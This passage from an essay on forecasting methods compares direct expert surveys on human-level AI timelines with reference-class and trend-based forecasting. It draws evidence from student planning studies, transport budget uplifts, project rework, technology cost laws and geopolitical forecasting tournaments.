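| Both pooled, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's reconstruction has 2110 for the middle FAOL date, where the published figure is 2116.)

The pooled forecast reaches 80 percent before either of the two forecasts it combines. An example with ten imaginary forecasters shows how this can happen. Three are sure that an event will come by 2040, four are sure that it will come between 2090 and 2100, and three are sure that it will never come. The average probability is 30 percent in 2040 and 70 percent in 2100, and never reaches 80. The median is zero in 2040 and 100 percent in 2100. The median looks much more confident because it depends only on the forecasters in the middle, while the average also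 includes the minorities at both ends.

Adamczewski found a similar pattern in the actual answers about FAOL for 2080 and 2100, with one cluster of probabilities near zero and another near 100 percent. A combined figure of 50 percent then reflects a split between two groups, and few people in either would give it as their own opinion. He chose the median mainly for convenience and has very low confidence that it is the better method.

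Adamczewski is more confident about pooling the two questions, because he thinks readers will otherwise choose the date they like. Among the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results, seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI, and one gave both. Still, pooling doesn't settle which question people understood. The pooled date of 2073 would keep half of any distortion the job questions introduced into the FAOL answers, and lose half of any improvement. Adamczewski replies that Grace and colleagues already pool the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so anyone who objects to pooling on principle should also object to 2047.

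### How survey makers respond

Asking a question in several wordings is useful even when the answers disagree, because their differences set a minimum for the uncertainty. Readers who know that the 2023 respondents put human-level AI 17, 34 or 93 years away, depending on the question, won't treat 2047 as a precise date when they plan. Adamczewski would rather report a range, such as a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. But combining wordings cancels their errors only if some give dates that are too early and others give dates that are too late by similar amounts, and the ESPAI's organizers had no way to choose a balanced set.

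Changes in forecasts between surveys may be more trustworthy than the forecast dates themselves, if the wording stays the same. Grace advises against changing a repeated survey even slightly without a very strong reason. In 2016, a typo made the HLMI question ask about 40 years instead of 50, and the 2023 questionnaire still asked about 40. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for HLMI and FAOL both moved earlier, and both shifts were significant among people who got the fixed-probabilities wording. Of the two wordings used in 2023, the one with the later HLMI forecast gave 34 years, which was still earlier than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022.

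This defense is weaker for 2016 to 2022, when the HLMI forecast moved one year earlier and the FAOL forecast moved 28 years later. Researchers' opinion appeared almost unchanged on one question and much more doubtful on the other. The forecasts for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey also moved later. A change in the answers is good evidence of a change in opinion when it appears under the different wordings, as it did in 2023.

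Grace also recommends watching people take the survey. The organizer asks one person to read each question aloud, say what they think it means and explain their answer. The organizer then repeats this with others until some of them aren't confused at all. This is slow, but it can show whether someone misread a question or has no belief about it, which is hard to tell from the statistics of thousands of responses. A few such interviews might have revealed the problem with LEAP's question about the future vote.

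Grace's most important advice for choosing between the two kinds of question is to ask people about what they know. Survey makers often want to learn something that follows from respondents' knowledge only by a chain of reasoning. AI researchers, for example, know what AI research looks like. From that, one can reason about when AI will reach some level of ability, and then about whether it might cause human extinction. The 2016 survey asked about all three. Grace thinks it is often better to ask about the first and do the rest of the reasoning oneself. She thinks such surveys are very good for learning what people believe, but she regards their unreliability as a guide to the future as one of the strongest findings of the 2016 round.

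The ESPAI's past-progress dates moved about as much between 2016 and 2023 as its direct dates for HLMI, even though the advice favors the past-progress question. The organizers varied the wording of every question about when a milestone would arrive, but in 2016 they had only one wording for past progress, so that survey could not show whether wording changes those answers. One could test this by asking half of the respondents what fraction of the distance their field has covered, and the other half how many times the distance already covered is still to go. People who would say "10 percent" to the first question should say "nine times" to the second. If they said "twice" instead, 20 years of progress would imply 40 more years rather than 180.

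## Tests on projects whose outcome is known

We can tell which of two answers was more accurate only once we know the outcome, although rewording a question can show that answers are unstable. Psychologists have compared the dates students expected to finish their work with the dates they finished, and governments have compared budgets with final costs. Some of these tests come close to comparing a direct question with a reference-class question, though they cover days or money more often than decades.

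### Students predicting their own work

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students near the end of an honors thesis when they would submit it. Four still hadn't finished two semesters later. The other 33 had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the students met their best-estimate date. They also gave a date assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could, and about half missed that date.

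The predictions still had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so students who named later dates generally finished later. A supervisor who knew that theses usually take 64 percent longer than students expect could have corrected the dates quite well.

Kahneman and Tversky's formula, which pulls a direct estimate toward the class average, would have done worse here. If earlier students had also taken 55.5 days on average and r were 0.77, a prediction of 33.9 days would become 55.5 − 0.77 × 21.6, or 38.9 days, which leaves most of the error in place. The formula moderates unusual estimates, but it can't remove optimism that everyone shares. To correct that optimism, the forecaster needs a record of how far past predictions missed.

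Buehler and colleagues had other students say their thoughts aloud while estimating when they would finish a school project. On average, 71 percent of their remarks were about plans and 1 percent were about past problems. Most could describe a time when they had been late, but they gave causes that were more temporary and more specific to that project than the causes they gave for a friend's lateness.

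In the experiment closest to a reference-class question, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer exercise that took about an hour. One group only predicted when they would finish. Another group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, and was told to keep this in mind. A third group did the same, then worked out the date they would finish if they behaved as usual and described how that might happen. The computer recorded when the students finished.

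| | No prompt | Recalled past assignments | Recalled and connected them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Average size of error, in days | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |

Recalling the past had no effect by itself. Connecting it to the present task removed the average bias because students who were now too pessimistic balanced those who were still too optimistic, but individual predictions were no closer to the truth. It is unclear whether thinking about the past was what helped, because the third group had also imagined events going more slowly than they had planned. Buehler and colleagues concede that this alone might have made the students more cautious.

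In all three groups the students made the final prediction themselves. Hanson's method would instead compute the date from the record alone. On average, students said they typically finished 1.3 days before a deadline. For the one-week deadline, this gives a forecast of 5.7 days, while students predicted 3.9 and took 4.3. For the two-week deadline, it gives 12.7 days, while they predicted 7.9 and took 9.1. The forecasts from the record would therefore have been too long by about three times as much as the average direct predictions were too short. Within each group, students' usual habits had a correlation of only 0.19 with when they finished, compared with 0.66 for their predictions.

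This is one short exercise, and the assignments the students remembered may have been longer or duller. But the students had every reason to think those assignments were similar and would have been wrong to rely on them, which is a difficulty with any reference class.

### When people misremember the record

Buehler and colleagues assumed that people know roughly how past tasks went but fail to use that knowledge. In 2005, Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and a colleague proposed instead that people expect tasks to be short because they remember past tasks as shorter than they were. *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2007) reports two experiments in which people misjudged past and future durations in similar ways. Experience with the task and a delay before answering affected both kinds of estimate alike. People did not underestimate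 the task when it was new to them.

The pattern also depends on task length. In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, Roy and Christenfeld (2008) studied tasks of 1 to 15 minutes. People overestimated the duration of tasks under two minutes and underestimated that of longer ones, both when remembering and when predicting.

If this explanation is right, answers to reference-class questions can contain the same error the questions are supposed to avoid. Seymour Fox gave Kahneman his estimate of seven to ten years from memory. If he remembered the other teams' work as taking less time than it did, a forecast based on his answer would also be too early, though less obviously so than the team's own guesses.

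The remedy is to look the times up. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) told students how long an earlier task had really taken them before they predicted the next one. The task was counting papers in one experiment and writing an essay in another. In a further experiment, they recruited people in places such as fast food restaurants and video arcades and gave them other people's average time instead. Predictions became more accurate in all three. The last experiment resembles the question put to Fox, except that the times were measured rather than remembered, and it is good evidence for asking about finished cases when someone has measured them.

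Both explanations could be partly true. Buehler's students recalled how close to the deadline they had finished, not how long the work took, so their results aren't evidence for or against the memory explanation.

A past-progress question is vulnerable to a different memory error. The expert knows how many years have passed but has to remember where the field stood at the start. Someone who has forgotten how little worked twenty years ago will underestimate the fraction of the distance covered since then, and the extrapolated date will be too late. Researchers can't give the expert a measured answer, as Roy and colleagues did, because the distance has no agreed unit.

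### From past overruns to a budget

Builders do keep records, and Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned them into a forecasting procedure. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out three steps:

1. Choose a reference class of finished projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new one.
2. Work out the distribution of outcomes in that class, such as how far each project's final cost exceeded its budget.
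3. Place the new project in the distribution.

Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi applied this to British transport projects in 2004. Of the 172 finished road projects they used, 40 percent had cost overruns of 10 percent or less, and 80 percent had overruns of 32 percent or less. A government that will accept a 20 percent risk of going over budget should therefore add 32 percent to the estimate. Flyvbjerg calls this addition an uplift.

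| Type of project | Uplift for a 50% risk of overrun | Uplift for a 20% risk of overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |

If planners estimate that a motorway will cost £100 million, the budget becomes £115 million if they accept an even chance of an overrun, or £132 million if they accept a one-in-five chance. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, a British government document, describes the traditional practice as adding a fixed contingency, often 10 percent. In Flyvbjerg's sample, an extra 10 percent would have covered the overrun on only two roads in five.

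The first recorded use of reference-class forecasting was on a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the plan for the Scottish Parliament. Using the rail uplifts, it calculated that the project would need £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget, and £400 million to reduce the risk of an overrun to 20 percent.

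The method still relies on human judgment, which Flyvbjerg says it bypasses, because the uplift is a percentage of a direct estimate. Most of the final figure is the planners' £100 million, corrected using the record of past forecasts. Hanson's procedure is quite different because it discards the direct answer and needs no such record.

The correction works only if future planners err as past ones did. Flyvbjerg thinks many low estimates are deliberate, because cities compete for national funds and the project that looks cheapest wins. A promoter who knows an uplift will be added can start from a lower figure. Flyvbjerg expected his method to help little where deliberate underestimation is the main problem, unless governments also penalize misleading forecasts.

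### Did the budgets improve?

The best evidence for reference-class forecasting comes from *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021), which compared 39 large British transport projects approved after the government adopted the method with 68 American ones that used other methods. The British projects went over budget by 5 percent on average. An earlier review of 50 British public projects had found an average overrun of 38 percent.

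That comparison makes the method look more effective than it was, because the earlier review wasn't confined to transport, while 35 of Park's 39 projects were roads. In Flyvbjerg's data, the average overrun for roads was 20.4 percent. If planners had kept making the same errors and the government had added 15 percent to their estimates, the average overrun would have been 1.204/1.15 − 1, or 4.7 percent. Park found 4.66 percent for the British roads. Costs vary so much that such a close match is partly luck, but it suggests that the uplift reduced overruns by about the expected amount, and that planning itself hadn't become much better or worse.

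Park's comparison of targets is more convincing. It shows that only the British budgets were roughly calibrated. They were meant to be sufficient half the time, and 62 percent of projects stayed within them. With only 39 projects, a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in ten if the true rate were exactly half. American budgets were meant to be sufficient 70 percent of the time but were sufficient only 53 percent of the time, a shortfall too large to attribute to chance.

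The British budgets for single projects, however, ranged from 58 percent too high to 176 percent too low, and their errors had a larger standard deviation than the American ones (40 percentage points against 27). As in the students' computer exercise, using the record corrected the average but didn't make individual forecasts more precise. Park also counted only completed projects, so the worst ones may be missing. The Treasury asks for the same adjustment to schedules, but the Department for Transport applies it only to costs, so Park's results don't show whether the method improves forecasts of dates.

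Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, did test forecasts of dates. They compared reference-class forecasting with Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a project plan many times with random variations, and with earned value management, which projects the outcome from progress so far. Reference-class forecasting did best for both time and cost. According to a review by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), *Reference class forecasting*, this test used a single construction project and four reference classes, ranging from construction in general to the finishing of offices. The method did best only when the class was similar enough to the project.

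*The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019) offers contrary evidence from a Danish program to replace the country's railway signals. The organization in charge had used reference-class forecasting to set a budget of 23.6 billion kroner, which parliament granted in 2009. By about 2017, managers expected to spend the whole reserve of 4.3 billion kroner, finish at least nine years late, and deliver less than they had promised. Themsen concludes that the method doesn't make estimates more accurate, because the people who produce them have interests that no technique can remove.

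One failure can't show that, because a budget with an even chance of being exceeded should fail half the time, and even a cautious one will sometimes fail. The Danish case is more useful as a warning about measurement. When a budget is fixed, problems can cause delays or a smaller project instead, and a study that measures only costs will miss them.

Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles and found mostly positive results for reference-class forecasting, and most of the exceptions make sense. In Iceland, where road estimates already relied on past data and were fairly accurate, a study of 110 projects found no urgent need to switch. For 420 Turkish public buildings, reference classes gave the best estimates before the design existed, and other statistical methods did afterward. This suggests that reference classes help most when little is known about the project. Among 57 hydropower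 projects financed by the World Bank, reference-class forecasting would have stopped some bad ones, but it would also have been too cautious, rejecting some that were worth building.

Choosing the reference class remained the main difficulty. In a study of 52 projects, forecasts became more accurate as researchers matched more of a project's properties, but each added property left fewer cases and made the result less reliable. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so there are no cases to match. The proposed solution is to use projects of similar novelty and complexity.

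### Ninety percent done

Project managers routinely ask their teams what percentage of the work is done, which is a version of the past-progress question. They call a problem that often occurs the "90% syndrome". Ford and Sterman (1999), in *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome*, describe projects that reach about 90 percent completion on the original schedule, then stall, and finish after about twice the planned time.

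Their example is a computer chip that its makers planned to complete in 34 weeks. In week 34 they reported 79 percent. Simple extrapolation gives 34 × 0.21/0.79, or nine more weeks, but the chip took another 47. A manager at one company that Ford and Sterman worked with said that products there took on average 225 percent of the projected time, "plus or minus a project." If that average had applied to the chip, the forecasts would have compared like this:

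| Forecast | Finish |
|---|---|
| Original plan | Week 34 |
| Simple extrapolation from 79 percent | Week 43 |
| Plan × 2.25, from past projects | Week 77 |
| Actual | Week 81 |

Ford and Sterman chose the chip project to illustrate the syndrome, so it is weak evidence of how often extrapolation fails. But it does show how extrapolating from a project's own progress differs from using the record of finished projects, though both can be taken for the outside view. Only the record of finished projects included the stall at the end, because the unfinished project hadn't reached it yet.

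Abdel-Hamid (1988), in *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*, studied the problem with a computer model of a NASA software project. He traced it to a combination of two causes: managers had underestimated the size of the job, and they couldn't measure progress accurately because unfinished software is hard to see. Ford and Sterman, summarizing his work, say that flaws stayed hidden until a late testing phase. They add that the syndrome also occurs in projects whose size everyone understood from the start, partly because engineers conceal mistakes in the hope that another team will have to admit a delay first.

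The consultant Kenneth Cooper gave the fullest account of the hidden part. Cooper (1993), in *The Rework Cycle*, divides finished work into work that is really done and work that contains errors nobody has found. If a fraction q of the work is right each time, the rest must be done again, and some of that again, so the total effort is

1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + … = 1/q

times the original amount. At q = 0.2, the team does everything five times over. Cooper estimated that advanced military aerospace designs typically went through at least four rounds of rework, while commercial software, often adapted from earlier products, needed one and a half at most. The larger the technological leap, the more rework a project had. Until someone finds the errors, all of this work counts as progress.

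In his simulations, a project could be reported as 70 percent complete when it had used only 30 percent of the effort it would eventually take. After two years of steady work, simple extrapolation gives about 10 more months from the reported figure and 56 from the real one.

Extrapolating from reported progress can also make a project seem further from completion than it is. One of Cooper's clients had a thousand people on a project that seemed two-thirds to three-quarters complete, and a year later it seemed no further along. Cooper estimated that the team had done 25 to 30 percent of the actual work in that year, much of it finding and fixing old mistakes. Anyone extrapolating from that year's reports would have concluded that the project would never end. Cooper's figures come from a model fitted to dozens of projects, and he notes that consultants seldom work on easy projects, so ordinary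 progress reports are probably less misleading than these.

Earned value management gives each planned piece of work a budgeted value, adds up the value of the pieces completed, and projects the finish from the rate so far. In *Empirical Evaluation of Earned Value Management Forecasting Accuracy for Time and Cost* (2015), Batselier and Vanhoucke tested the method on real projects, which they said nobody had done adequately, and found that it could give highly accurate forecasts. In their comparison a year later, it was still less accurate than reference-class forecasting, and Cantarelli and colleagues list a further study of 23 construction projects with the same ranking. Batselier and Vanhoucke also combined the methods in *Improving project forecast accuracy by integrating earned value management with exponential smoothing* (2017). Exponential smoothing gives recent progress more weight,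 which is one answer to the problem of choosing a window.

### Other people's work

Researchers asked about human-level AI are mostly forecasting other people's work, and observers make different mistakes from people forecasting their own. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 new students details about someone from the computer exercise and asked when that person would finish. The people doing the exercise had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. The observers predicted 8.5. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the person's past record, which almost none of the people doing the exercise had done, but the observers' errors were no smaller on average.

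Observers who saw only the person's plans, not their record, still predicted 8.0 days. So most of their caution came from being outsiders rather than from the record. People's dates for their own projects are too early, but this result weakens the case for assuming the same of experts' dates for AI. The finding that people don't underestimate how long unfamiliar tasks take weakens it further, since nobody has built human-level AI before. The students also had deadlines, which strongly influenced when they finished, and a research field has none.

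The evidence on percent complete seems to carry over better, because the difficulty lies in judging unfinished work. A construction manager has a list of everything that needs doing, but a researcher who says that robotics is 5 percent of the way to human ability has to guess what is on the list. Fields also have undiscovered rework, in methods that look like progress until people find that they don't extend to harder problems. Newcomers have had less time to see this happen, which may be one reason their answers in the 2016 ESPAI implied earlier dates than the veterans' answers did.

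Hidden rework alone would make even the veterans' dates too early, because the field would have come less far than it seems. But a research field, unlike a building project, may also find a shortcut. The project evidence therefore gives good reason to distrust a reported fraction, but much less reason to move the date earlier or later.

Cooper advised managers to take a finished project, plot the percentage complete that people reported at each stage against the actual percentage, and use the curve to correct reports on the next project. Researchers could try this on subfields that have since reached human level, if someone asked experts along the way what fraction of the progress to that level their subfield had made.

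## Tests on technologies and world events

Students and builders partly control whether their forecasts come true, because a student can work harder as a thesis deadline approaches and a builder can cut corners to stay within budget. People who forecast the price of solar panels or the fall of a foreign government have little control over the outcome, and the same is true of most researchers who answer surveys about human-level AI. Several studies of technology costs and world events have compared the accuracy of expert judgment with that of extrapolation from past data.

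### Two laws of falling cost

The extrapolations for technology mostly use one of two formulas. Moore's law, in its general form, makes cost fall by a constant percentage each year:

C(t) = C<sub>0</sub> × e<sup>−mt</sup>,

where t is time in years and m is the rate of decline. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, makes cost depend on x, the total number of units ever produced:

C(x) = C<sub>1</sub> × x<sup>−w</sup>.

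Every doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2<sup>−w</sup>. If w is 0.32, for example, each doubling lowers the cost by about 20 percent.

Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecast when total production grows at a steady rate. If total production doubles every three years and each doubling lowers the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls by about 7 percent every year, a constant rate of the kind Moore's law assumes. If total production instead starts doubling every two years, the cost after ten years would be 48 percent of today's by the old yearly trend and 33 percent by Wright's law. A forecaster who uses Wright's law therefore also has to forecast production.

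Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, with between 10 and 39 years of data for each. They picked a past year, fitted each formula to the data before it, and forecast the later costs. Wright's law did best. Moore's law came close because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. Wright's law also had some advantage in the test because it predicts cost from the level of production, which a real forecaster wouldn't know in advance.

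Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminum were among the easiest to forecast. One formula that combined Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but predicted so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

Simple extrapolation from a past-progress answer assumes a straight line rather than a constant percentage change. Suppose a device cost $100 ten years ago, costs $50 now, and will become useful at $10. The price has fallen by $5 a year and has $40 left to fall, so a straight line gets there in 8 years. But if progress is measured by how many devices $100 buys, the number has risen from one to two in ten years and must reach ten, which takes another 80 years on a straight line. A constant percentage gives 23 years on either measure. The tests on 62 technologies support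 using a constant percentage for costs.

### Experts and trends in energy

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison of experts with trends, in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They collected energy cost forecasts from expert elicitations, which are structured surveys in which specialists give a future value and a range around it. They then produced forecasts from the same period with four models based on Wright's or Moore's law, and compared both sets with the costs observed in 2019.

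They could do this for six technologies: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolysis cell for making hydrogen (CORDIS, *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*). According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a release from one of the institutes involved, the forecasts looked at most ten years ahead. The study's database includes 25 sets of elicitations from 2007 to 2016.

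The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the observed 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' medians were also closer to the observed cost for five of the six technologies. The second result matters because a forecaster can always include the right answer by giving a very wide range.

Five out of six is only modest evidence. If experts and models were equally good and the technologies were independent, one side would win at least five about 22 percent of the time. The technologies also weren't independent, since the same climate policies and investors affected several of them. CMCC reports that Meng and colleagues warned against concluding that models do better in most cases. The finding that the experts' ranges were too narrow is more convincing. It matches the earlier experiment with a hundred numbers, in which ranges that people stated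 directly were also too narrow.

The experts could look up past costs and also knew about new designs and plans that weren't yet in any dataset, while the models were based only on the assumption that past rates of change would continue. At least for these technologies, the experts' extra information, which is supposed to justify asking them directly, did not make up for whatever went wrong in their judgment.

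Expert forecasts and trend-based forecasts both underestimated progress for five of the six technologies, with median forecasts for 2019 that were higher than the actual cost. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason was structural change across the energy sector, driven by policy, social and market forces. In wind, Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, found that even the low-cost estimates from its 2015 expert survey, to which the experts gave a 10 percent chance, had been too high. It also estimated that onshore costs had recently fallen by 35 to 46 percent per doubling, two to four times the long-term rate, so a forecast based on the long-term rate would also have underestimated the decline.

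Halkjelsvik and colleagues' work on everyday tasks suggests that an expert's date and an extrapolated one err in opposite directions. The energy forecasts fit this idea poorly, since averaging the two dates would have left most of the error.

The experts' pessimism may also have been specific to a few successful technologies. Offshore wind costs fell faster than any of the 2014 forecasts examined by the researcher Ajay Gambhir, according to Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*. *Clean technology cost projections*, published in 2025, says that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries. But people study these technologies partly because their costs fell so much, and the same experts would probably look optimistic if they were judged on technologies that disappointed.

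These studies forecast the cost at a given date. If we instead forecast when the cost will cross some threshold, the error in years depends on how fast the cost falls. Suppose a forecast has the right rate of decline but puts the cost 30 percent too high. The forecast date will be about two and a half years late if costs fall by 10 percent a year, and 13 years late if they fall by 2 percent a year.

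### Whether and when

Reviews of older technology forecasts cover many more kinds of event. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, looked at nine attributes of past forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones.

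However, experts predicted the most events that actually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. This distinction is useful for AI, since a researcher might know quite well that a problem is solvable but have little idea when it will be solved. The comparison may not be entirely fair to experts, though. Analysts can only use a quantitative method when there is something to measure, so experts may get more of the hard cases.

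The forecasts Fye and colleagues reviewed were as likely to be too late as too early, whereas students' and planners' forecasts of their own projects tended to be too early. This makes it even harder to justify moving every expert's date for AI later because of the planning fallacy.

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but they could not explain why. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) found a similar pattern among 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted in 1967 for the last third of the 20th century. Fewer than half of the forecasts were good and timely, but about 80 percent of those about computers and communication were correct. Because the forecasts had a 33-year window, they are better evidence of how well forecasters can predict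 which innovations will arrive than of how well they can predict when.

Extrapolating from measured data also becomes less useful the further ahead one looks. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The ten extra years increased the expected error from a factor of two to a factor of about five, even though the technology had over three decades of cost data. The median answer in Hanson's survey implies 380 years, almost ten times as long as any record Nagy and colleagues used.

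### Letting experts judge the technology and records give the rate

New technologies have no cost record to extrapolate. Forecasters can instead ask experts about a technology's characteristics and take its rate of progress from older technologies that share them. In *Considering technology characteristics to project future costs of direct air capture*, Sievert, Schmidt and Steffen (2024) did this for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Experts rated how complex each component was and how much it had to be customized. The researchers then assigned each component the range of learning rates found in mature technologies with similar ratings.

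This comes closer to a reference-class question than anything else in energy research, because the experts don't make the forecast themselves. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt, 2026) reports that in a test on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the method's projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. It also reports that the method is more reliable than asking experts for costs. But wide ranges make overlap easier, and the researchers already knew how these three technologies had turned out when they chose the method. Two of its three developers co-wrote the 2026 paper.

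Mueller and colleagues applied it to geothermal power, where experts expected lower costs than the historical record suggests, the opposite of solar and wind. They listed all 514 plants built since 1950 and found cost data for 206. Costs had risen by about 20 percent with each doubling of total capacity, with a 90 percent interval from 3 to 41 percent. The International Energy Agency, however, had used expert elicitation to project that costs could fall by as much as 80 percent by 2035. Even if geothermal costs fell by 34 percent per doubling, as one study found for solar power, total capacity would have to double almost four times, to about fifteen times what has been built so far, to achieve that reduction.

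The experts are counting on two new kinds of geothermal plant that depend less on finding natural hot water underground. Eleven specialists rated both as more complex than existing plants and as needing similar or slightly less customization. Mueller and colleagues therefore don't expect costs to fall rapidly worldwide, but they think faster progress is possible in places like the United States, where costs had fallen by 18 percent per doubling while New Zealand's rose by 53 percent. The choice of cost record matters here too, and we won't know who was right about 2035 for some years.

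The computation also involves judgment. *The structure of technological learning*, an October 2026 study of electrolysis, found that reasonable models can give materially different projections from the same learning rate. Suppose manufacturers have built one gigawatt of each of two designs, and then add two gigawatts of the first. If all lessons from each design apply to the other, total experience has doubled, and a 20 percent learning rate lowers the cost by 20 percent. If none do, experience with the first design has tripled and its cost falls by 30 percent. Combining several AI subfields to produce one date raises much the same problem.

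### Scoring forecasts of world events

Political events usually don't involve a cost or other steadily changing quantity, so forecasters give a probability that something will happen by a deadline. Tournaments score these probabilities with the Brier score, which *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* defines as the sum of the squared differences between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 for what happened and 0 for what didn't.

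One question was whether Bashar al-Assad would lose Syria's presidency by the end of 2016. Suppose a forecaster gave this a 20 percent chance, and so an 80 percent chance that he would stay. He stayed, so the score is

(0.2 − 0)² + (0.8 − 1)² = 0.08.

If he had lost power, the score would have been 0.8² + 0.8², or 1.28. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. On a question with two answers, someone who says 50 percent always gets 0.5.

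Under this rule, forecasters can expect their best score when they give the probability they believe. If a forecaster correctly thinks Assad has an 80 percent chance of staying, saying 80 percent gives an average score of 0.32. Saying 100 percent would give a score of 0 four times out of five and 2 the fifth time, for a worse average of 0.4.

Before the best-known tournaments, Philip Tetlock ran a smaller one with political experts from 1987 to 2003. Kokotajlo (2019) reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that many did worse than chance, and that simple extrapolations of each case's own trend beat all the experts. Formal statistical models did better still. This result favors extrapolation, and it is relevant to Hanson's method because the successful trends came from the case itself and not from a set of finished cases. But Tetlock took the trends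 from recorded data and did not ask the experts to estimate them.

### What the Good Judgment Project found

The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community's research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers forecast hundreds of events, mostly between a month and a year ahead. On the second year's questions, the best individual scored 0.14, where lower is better and random guessing would have scored 0.53. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting tournaments*, attribute the project's success to training, teamwork, grouping the best forecasters together and combining forecasts with an algorithm.

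The training is the part most relevant to reference classes, which the project called comparison classes. Trainees learned about these classes and were told to look up how often similar events had happened. In a master class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock singled out comparison classes as a simple rule for making a first estimate. The project randomly assigned volunteers to receive the training or not, so better forecasters couldn't choose to take it.

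*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent over four years. That is a worthwhile gain for so little training, but it won't turn a poor forecaster into a great one. Someone who always says 80 percent and is right 80 percent of the time scores 0.32. Improving that score by 6 to 11 percent is about the same as saying 82 or 83 percent and being right that often.

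The experiment doesn't show how much reference classes contributed, if at all. The same course taught people to average several estimates, use statistical models and watch for common biases, and Chang and colleagues leave it to future work to find out which parts helped. Trained volunteers also made more forecasts per question, so some of the benefit may have come from more frequent updating. Reference classes plausibly helped, since Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) say in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that the training encouraged people to use them.

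More specific evidence comes from the forecasters' explanations. The project asked trained volunteers to tag each explanation with the principles they had used, and they tagged 69 percent. According to Kokotajlo, using comparison classes was the only principle in the course that had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used text analysis instead of people's own tags in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* They found that top forecasters used more comparison classes, wrote more about the past, and weighed conflicting considerations more.

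These correlations could have other causes. A question about whether a president will survive an election year has an obvious comparison class and may also be easier than a question about an unprecedented crisis. People who are careful enough to look up a base rate (how often an event has happened in similar cases) are probably careful in other ways. Karvetski and colleagues also found that training and teamwork made people's explanations more like those of top forecasters. This is further evidence that such habits can be taught, but it doesn't separate the effect of using base rates from the effects of the other habits.

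The project tested how people reason. Trained and untrained volunteers all answered the same direct questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Nobody asked them only for the record of similar past events so that an analyst could compute the probability. The results therefore support teaching experts to use reference classes when they answer direct questions, but only indirectly support replacing those questions with reference-class questions.

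### A base rate first, then an adjustment

Tetlock's usual advice is to start from the outside view and then adjust for the particulars of the case. For the South China Sea question, a forecaster might begin by counting past incidents. If there were deaths in four of the previous ten years (a made-up figure), the base rate for a full year is 40 percent. With only four months left, it falls to

1 − 0.6<sup>1/3</sup> ≈ 16 percent.

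The forecaster would then consider what is different this year. If two navies have just sent more patrols, the final answer might be 25 percent.

The order matters because people tend to adjust too little from their starting point, as builders do when they set safety margins. Someone who starts with a vivid story about a naval clash may estimate 70 percent and then come down only to 50. Kahneman made the same recommendation for projects, and Kahneman and Tversky's formula for correcting a direct estimate combines the same two inputs.

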